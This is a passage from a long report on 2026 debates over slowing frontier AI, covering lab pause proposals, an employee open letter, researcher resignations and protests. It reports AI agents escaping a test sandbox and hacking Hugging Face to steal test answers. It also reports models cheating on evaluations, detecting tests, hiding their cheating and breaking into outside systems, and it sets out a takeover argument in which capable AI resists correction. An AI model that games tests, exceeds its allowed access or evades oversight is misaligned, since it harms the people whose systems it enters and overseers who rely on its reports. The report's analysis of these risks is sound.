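The waiting period looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown.

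Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work, which would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted good publicity. Outsiders cannot verify whether the delay was real, and they would have the same problem with every lab in a joint pause.

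### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

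They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options. A shared measure would help with verification, because labs can't keep to a common limit unless they agree on how to tell when someone has passed it.

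However, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The Information, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, expected OpenAI to discover how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

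OpenAI also said that an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment in September, and that it had responded by pausing work on its strongest models, both training and testing. It said the pause had put it at a disadvantage against competitors, and argued for shared rules so that careful labs don't lose out.

### How close this comes to a conditional pause

No chief executive had made the promise by early December. Anthropic's delay goes further than the marchers asked in one way, because Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for its competitors. But the delay lasts only a few weeks, covers one stage of work on one model, and doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything if other labs stop.

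Amodei rejected the wider idea the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason doesn't count against a conditional pause, because authoritarian states would have to stop too. The other two still do, and they suggest that Amodei might value a joint pause less than the Anthropic Institute's post implied. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

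OpenAI's proposal resembles the demand more in form, since it is a public commitment that OpenAI wants every lab to share. But labs could keep building up to each limit, and nobody can tell how much the proposal would restrict them until someone sets the first limit.

Embedded evaluators may be the most useful step towards a conditional pause, though they attracted the least attention. They are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Since September, Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier lab. They would have a good chance of noticing a secret training run, which would raise *p* in the two-lab example. They would also have to work inside Chinese labs before the condition could hold worldwide, and so far the two governments have got only as far as an incident-reporting hotline.

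### Whether the protests had any influence

Neither company credited the protesters. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* linked the timing of Amodei's September essay to Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days earlier. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Berkowitz saw several sources of pressure, including public fear of AI, the unpopularity of data centres and members of Congress looking for votes before the midterm elections.

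The labs' wording also suggests that their own employees influenced them. On 28 July, 17 days after the march, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay has a very similar title, and Altman used the same phrase when he endorsed it, whereas the marchers had spoken of a pause. Labs can also ignore a few hundred people on a Saturday more easily than staff they would struggle to replace.

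The marches may still have helped indirectly. Mehta argued for them on the grounds that outside pressure gets people inside the labs the resources they need, and a lab employee who watched the July march could have signed the letter that month. No one has produced evidence that this happened. Stop The AI Race was later one of the partners in a national walkout on 20 October, which included a rally outside OpenAI.

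Elliot Callender, 22, started a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on about 23 November and was on his eighth day when the November announcements came. Anthropic had planned to begin the training run that month, so it had probably decided on the delay before he arrived or soon afterwards. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found him still there on 2 December.

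## AI company employees who called for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a way to slow AI development down later if necessary. Many people took it as a demand for the slowdown itself, and ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it that way.

### What the signatories asked for

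The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

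Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He admired the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The signatories' comments vary widely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a rushed reaction in a crisis. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees wanted a slowdown in July.

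Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, found the letter too soft. He wrote that a bridge's engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes when experts disagreed about whether the bridge was likely to collapse.

A security breach earlier that month had alarmed many people in the industry. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, in a closed environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

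### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 names, of which 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The rest came from smaller labs and from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The total had reached 1,293 two days later, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

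Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that by that evening 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed. He put Google DeepMind's share at 1.9 per cent, but it may be lower because some of the Google signatories may work elsewhere in the company. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

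On the saved list, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. That is a large share for a letter signed by Anthropic's chief executive, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies only after it was published, so early signers could not be sure how their managers would react.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The protest was unusual because these employees and most of their bosses wanted the government to act, whereas Google's petitioners wanted action from their employer. Meta was the exception, as Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day its chief scientist signed that the other labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

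The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the labs could simply stop, since they were the ones building the models. This is a fair challenge to Amodei but a weaker one to a research engineer, who can resign but can't halt a training run. The executives' defence is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, which the marchers' conditional pause was meant to solve.

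A much smaller group had issued a similar letter in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported. They wanted AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. In 2026, hundreds of employees put their names to a warning about AI with their companies' support, but they did not direct at any particular company the kind of criticism that the earlier group wanted to protect.

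### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his thread on X, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that those at Anthropic had, but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

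Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American labs. He thought that preventing a global race might also require a bigger sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he directed his main call to action at other AI researchers, which left most of his readers with nothing to do.

He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore about taking part in the race at all, and he reported no misconduct that an investigator could look into.

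Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. They were Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. By September 2026 a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, so Coxon had an audience that was already angry with the industry. Lichtenberg also warned that a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. The number of views shows how many people were ready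 to worry about AI, but it isn't evidence that Coxon was right.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". Robinson argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants labs to be as rigorous as nuclear power stations, whose operators can't wait for an accident to find out what is wrong.

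OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices and slows down when it needs to. But its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams had already left in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The company had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though no reports link the dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

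### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI models possible, wrote in an open letter on 8 October that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and said that none of them is ready to build advanced AI safely.

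Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". But he accepted that there are real reasons to stay at the labs, above all that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders.

Some safety work is possible only inside a lab. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Anthropic would have given Claude a character without him, but he presumably thought he could improve it. Employees who stay can also speak publicly, at least at Anthropic, as Hubinger and Marks did.

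Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that his former colleagues face a dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. His move avoids some of this dilemma because METR can use what he learned at Anthropic to check the labs from outside, although it can only check what the companies let it see.

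OpenAI's history is the best evidence for Bengio's side, because safety staff there had influence only as long as the company wanted them to. In May 2024, the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, less than a year after promising it a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, The Next Web reported.

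The right choice probably depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by quitting he stopped contributing to the race and did little harm to safety. A researcher who tests whether the next model is dangerous may be one of very few people able to raise the alarm. Bengio's advice is much better for people in Coxon's position than for that researcher. Lab staff also have more bargaining power while they are hard to replace, and they lose most of it when they resign.

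### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. In November, they described models far more powerful than anything either company had released, and said many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said testers had found the models hard, and in some cases impossible, to control, even internally.

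*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, but their accounts don't show what proportion of the staff agreed with them, and outsiders can't test a model they have never used. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

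Anthropic was right about internal use, because a model that never reaches customers can still write code and run experiments for the lab. The July signatories worried most about this kind of automated AI research. One of them, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, had warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine.

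### Why they fear losing control

Most of these warnings depend on the same argument, which has four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors.
2. Each new generation then arrives sooner, and progress outruns people's ability to check it.
3. Nobody can verify a system's aims, meaning the results that it will reliably work towards, so a lab may give power to a system with the wrong ones.
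4. A capable system with the wrong aims resists correction, because it would achieve less if people retrained it or switched it off.

A program whose only aim is to get a high score on a test has a reason to avoid anyone who might interrupt it, even if it has no feelings or hatred of people.

#### AI takes over AI research

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there, wrote in his comment on the July letter that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, no longer writes code, according to the comments akrolsmir saved with the list. Cloud gives Claude high-level instructions, and Claude runs experiments to test ideas. A year earlier, Cloud had used it only to suggest additions and answer questions.

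Writing most of a lab's code is less dramatic than it sounds, because research involves more than code and Cloud still tells Claude what to work on.

The runaway progress that the signatories feared depends on automating nearly all of AI research, including the hardest parts. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast. With nine-tenths automated, the limit is ten times as fast, and with 99 per cent it is a hundred times.

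The hardest part may be having good ideas. Cloud predicted that AI would do more and more, possibly until its development needed almost no human input.

AI has recently made major discoveries in mathematics, so it has some originality. Mathematics may be easier to automate because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method requires slow and expensive experiments. This step is well under way but incomplete, and Joseph wrote that he wasn't sure whether the speed-up would level off, or where.

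#### Progress outruns checking

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. The Hugging Face breach supports his point, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was monitoring its models in a test built to contain them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the Center for AI Safety raised concerns in September that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor for bad behaviour.

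AI can also speed up the checking. One person whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think a slowdown was pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much agents had helped the best alignment researchers. If safety researchers now get much more done in six months, a slowdown that gives them six extra months is worth more. But their faster work also means that checking won't necessarily fall behind. It will fall behind if labs use most of their AI labour to make models more capable, which competition encourages them to do.

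#### Nobody can verify a system's aims

A model's aims come from its training rather than from code that engineers write. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well on the examples it gets. Researchers can so far interpret those numbers only in part, so they mostly have to judge a model by its behaviour, which is a problem if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Coxon told Axios that models' ability to detect tests was "just a daily fact" of working with them. Notebookcheck reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every model in its cybersecurity tests cheated at least some of the time, and that models seemed to detect when they were being evaluated.

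Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A safe model always passes the lab's test, and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5 per cent. If it passes five different tests of this kind, the chance falls below half a per cent. But if a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well, it always passes too, so the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the lab runs.

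Real models fall somewhere between these cases. The institute caught them cheating, so tests do reveal some bad behaviour. A model can also recognise a test even if it behaves the same way outside tests. Even so, the evidence for this step is strong. When he signed the letter, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

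#### A capable system resists correction

OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions in July to improve a test score. Yoshua Bengio told diplomats in September that agents had tried to evade detection and had altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations' systems during tests that summer, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

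However, nobody reported that the prototype resisted when OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the breach and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had also reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's safety refusals for the test, so customers were using a more restrained version. The breach is good evidence that agents will break rules to reach a goal, but weak evidence that they would fight for control. Fighting for control is the least certain of the four steps. It is also hard to test safely, because a conclusive result would mean that people could not switch the system off.

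### How likely they think it is

Hubinger wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that he considers current models low-risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

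These are personal estimates, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Catastrophe is also a broader category than extinction. A person could reach a figure like Hubinger's without being very sure of any part of the argument. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the chance of all four at about 13 per cent. Accounting for the possibility that losing control doesn't lead to extinction would lower the figure further.

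### The objection that the argument is speculation

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Axios' editors called the September warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

The signatories can reply that much of the argument can now be tested. In 2023 no lab could have reported that AI wrote most of its code, and no AI agents were known to have escaped from a test and attacked another company. A failed forecast shows that the forecaster was wrong about the date, and people who expected AI to stay harmless have also been surprised. The objection counts against anyone who claims to know that disaster will come this decade, but it is much weaker against the July letter, because preparing a way to slow down makes sense even if the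 danger is unlikely.

### The objection that insiders exaggerate

Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic talk up the danger of AI to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. They also say the warnings are meant to raise the companies' valuations by making the technology seem powerful enough to be worth investing in. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, Huamani reported.

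Coxon is a poor example of an employee raising alarm to increase the value of his shares, since he gave up his Anthropic shares. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could still gain if alarming talk raised valuations, but few people would try to push up a company's share price by accusing it of gambling with lives. Benton's reply is about Hubinger, his former manager, who has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

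Suspicion of hype is a good reason to discount companies' claims about their own products, but it is a poor explanation of why people resign. Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, and more likely to join Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the cautious lab. Its employees can therefore be sincere and still be unrepresentative of AI experts. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

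### The objection that institutions would step in

A dangerous AI would have to get past companies, governments and security teams, and in 2026 these defenses sometimes worked. Hugging Face stopped the OpenAI agents by itself and reported the intrusion to the police. The US government restricted several models that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. A system trying to gain power would also need money, computer chips and people to act for it, and acquiring these takes time and leaves traces.

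These defences mostly apply once a model is on sale or an attack has begun. Benton worries that a lab could automate its research, or lose control of a model, without anyone outside finding out. He also argues that labs would currently risk breaking competition law if they agreed with each other to show restraint. He proposes requiring companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving and submit to independent assessment.

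Some legislators share his doubts. In September the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state AI safety laws in the country urged the labs to coordinate a slowdown. In their letter, they called such coordination probably the only mechanism "capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Institutions gave people time to react in 2026, when the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. People would have less time to react to a more capable system, particularly if its developers had not told anyone what it could do.

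## Job fears and extinction fears in one movement

In 2026, people who feared for their jobs and people who feared for humanity protested outside many of the same offices and occasionally in the same crowd. The Google petition and the July march had almost nothing in common, but some groups came closer to combining the two causes.

### What each group wants

Stop The AI Race has the narrowest aim, a promise by each major lab to pause if all the others do. In an invitation to a march planned for 27 June, the group's organisers complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. They didn't mention jobs. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development, which governments would have to enforce.

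Stop AI goes further. At a protest in February 2025, its members demanded the closure of OpenAI and a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can), according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Members also deliberately risk arrest by sitting in front of company doors.

QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT. At its March protest over OpenAI's military contract, most of the people Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, and several were already loyal customers of Anthropic. The boycott can punish OpenAI, but it does nothing to slow the AI race or protect jobs if customers move to another lab.

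Union leaders generally want AI introduced on better terms. In April the heads of many of the biggest US unions appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Her language was rather like that of Stop The AI Race organisers, but the union leaders were calling for an equitable rollout with workers in charge, and a halt would prevent any rollout of new models. UE, a union whose members include university staff, wants public and worker control of AI and an end to its use in mass surveillance and war, according to its *General Executive Board Welcomes New Members, Demands AI for Public Good*.

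| Group | Main demands | AI tools already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Stop The AI Race | Each lab promises to pause if all the others do | Employers keep them |
| PauseAI | A global halt to frontier development | Employers keep them |
| Stop AI | Closure of OpenAI and a ban on artificial general intelligence | Employers lose OpenAI's tools but keep the rest |
| QuitGPT | A boycott of ChatGPT | Users can switch to a rival |
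| Alphabet Workers Union | Voluntary exits, guaranteed severance and fairer ratings | Google keeps them |
| People's Tech Coalition | A say for workers over AI and limits on data collection | Employers keep them under new rules |

### An argument that joins the two fears

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told the QuitGPT protesters that if AI doesn't kill everybody, it will "take away everybody's power", and people will then die a slow death. He and several colleagues made a version of this argument in a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, their taxes and their spending. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks, and people who object have less to bargain with. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way even if no AI system rebelled.

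On this view, a layoff is a small, early part of the larger danger, and the two groups of protesters share a cause. Krueger's argument is weakest on politics, since retired people don't work but keep a great deal of influence by voting. The argument therefore holds only if voting loses its force too, perhaps because a government that can run its offices and army with AI no longer has to listen to the public. That could happen, but it is far removed from a severance dispute at Google, and few of the tech workers reporters interviewed in 2026 described their fears this way.

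### Slower deployment and outside oversight

Both camps want people outside the companies to have a say over AI. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, organised a declaration with priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", and its signatories included labour unions and a conservative think tank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. These groups don't necessarily share the institute's worst fears.

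They also have different kinds of oversight in mind. At a press conference in North Carolina in July, National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, called for nurses to have the right to override any AI output. That right would let a nurse stop a bad decision about a patient, but it wouldn't help her find out whether a lab is training a dangerous model. Anthropic has begun to let in embedded evaluators, who might find that out but would have no reason to look at hospital staffing.

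Slower deployment is an even weaker basis for agreement. If a lab kept a powerful new model for internal use, employers couldn't replace anyone with it, and workers could reasonably be relieved. But the lab could still use the model to automate AI research, so campaigners against extinction need limits on development, even if limits on sales might satisfy everyone else.

A moratorium on new data centres would come closest to serving both causes. Labs need data centres to train models and run them for customers, so a shortage would delay the next model and make today's agents more expensive relative to human workers. *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that National Nurses United wants a moratorium in North Carolina and that Sanders is pushing for one too. A ban in one state might only move construction to another.

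Other unions would lose from a moratorium. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades are already benefiting from the data centre boom. An electrician with two years of work on a data centre and a programmer whose job the data centre might eliminate can both belong to the labour movement. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that there are also divisions within unions, where some leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members.

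### Where the aims conflict

A union that negotiates severance or retraining accepts that its employer will keep using AI. Sixteen weeks' pay would do little to reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years. A halt to frontier models would still leave jobs at risk, because employers would keep every tool they have now.

Suppose today's AI could take over 30 of every 100 hours of work at a company, but managers have automated only 10. After a halt to AI development, they could still automate the other 20 and lay people off. Without a halt, later models might be able to take over 60 hours or more. A halt would therefore do almost nothing for an engineer who expects to lose their job next spring, but it could matter a great deal to a student planning a forty-year career.

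Sloan, one of the July marchers, said businesses would need decades to absorb the AI models they already have. If that is right, those models could keep causing job cuts for decades after every frontier lab had stopped training new ones.

Union contracts deal with existing tools more directly, but employers don't always respect them. Nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in New York went on strike and won a contract with protections against automation. Months later, the hospital laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI software, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's executive committee, said this violated the contract. The union can try to enforce it, an option Google's petitioners didn't have. A pause on frontier models would not have helped the nurses.

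### Why a healthcare union backed the July march

The National Union of Healthcare Workers endorsed the July march on the AI labs, although it represents therapists and social workers, not programmers. Its dispute with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, probably explains the endorsement better than fear of superintelligence does.

According to NUHW, Kaiser uses an automated system to decide what kind of mental health care patients in Northern California need, and no licensed clinician reviews the result. California law requires a licensed professional to make medical decisions. The union has complained to state and federal regulators, and its members say that fewer triage staff and more automated screening have led to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. The complaint is about patients as well as jobs, so the union already had a reason to distrust companies that deploy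 AI faster than anyone can check it.

An endorsement takes little effort from a union, but on 18 March NUHW's members went on strike against Kaiser over AI at work. The California Nurses Association expected more than 23,000 of its members to join them for the day, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. Three days later, Stop The AI Race drew nearly 200 people to its first San Francisco march. Healthcare workers have a union that can call a strike and a particular employer to strike against, and the marchers had neither. Still, the comparison suggests that the campaign for a pause would gain a lot if unions sent their members as well as endorsing it.

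### The protests from September to November

The autumn protests mostly addressed job fears and extinction fears separately. On 1 September dozens of workers gathered at San José City Hall to launch the People's Tech Coalition, an alliance of unions, non-profits and residents. They wanted control over their personal data, stronger rules for AI at work and a say in decisions about new technology, and they supported SB 947, the bill on automated firing. Richard Barnes, who works at a Safeway supermarket, told San José Spotlight that shop workers worried mainly about self-checkout machines but that the rally had been a "wake-up call". The coalition also opposes software that landlords use to set rents, but none of its demands concerned frontier models.

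On 17 September about two dozen people protested against AI outside Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, according to Torrez's (2026) report for the television station KTVU, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Salesforce was a natural target for people angry about jobs, since its chief executive had boasted of needing thousands fewer support staff, but it isn't one of the labs that Stop The AI Race wants to pause. The rally took place nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but the public attention to his warning had brought very few people out to protest.

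Indybay, a site where anyone can publish, carried accounts of two further protests, one at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September and the other a march on 14 November. The march reportedly made demands about both job automation and halting AI, which would make it the clearest case of a common platform. But without reports from established outlets, it is hard to know how many people came or what most of them wanted.

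The national walkout on 20 October is better evidence of an alliance. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, launched in August, and its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the group held rallies in 50 cities and wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Unions had therefore helped found a group whose demand went well beyond an equitable rollout. Max Blair of Stop The AI Race spoke outside OpenAI's office, where protesters carried signs about water and unelected technology companies. But only about two dozen people attended in San Francisco, which suggests the alliance was stronger among leaders than among their supporters.

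The largest of these gatherings was on 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and that police arrested four for blocking the front doors. One was Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder who had gone on hunger strike there a year earlier. Police planned to give all four a ticket and a court date, then release them. Pho noted that Anthropic had warned investors in its paperwork for the sale that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

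Many in the crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would directly protect only AI researchers' jobs. Others worried about a financial bubble, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Coxon and Krueger were both there. Krueger had told Platformer in March that he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition".

At a separate protest the same day, outside the Nasdaq exchange's site in New York, the group Stop Funding Billionaires objected that pension funds would buy Anthropic shares and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses if the price collapsed, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). Protesters there also opposed military uses of AI. The ban on recursive self-improvement that the San Francisco protesters wanted would probably reduce Anthropic's share price, so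 it could cause some of the losses that the New York group feared.

### Which danger worries the public more

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. The finding came from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. Seismic would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes this one more believable.

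People may still be very worried about the danger they rank last, and many express concern about both when polls ask about each separately. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that summer, about four in ten people were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

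Those two figures differ partly because of how the questions were worded. "Too many people out of work" covers anything from a bad recession to the end of employment, so it is easy to agree with, while YouGov described the most extreme outcome possible. All of these surveys also predate the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, and fear of extinction may have grown since. Even so, a campaign that wants broad support would do better to start with jobs. Irreplaceable seems to have understood this, as it set out to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" in general.

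### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

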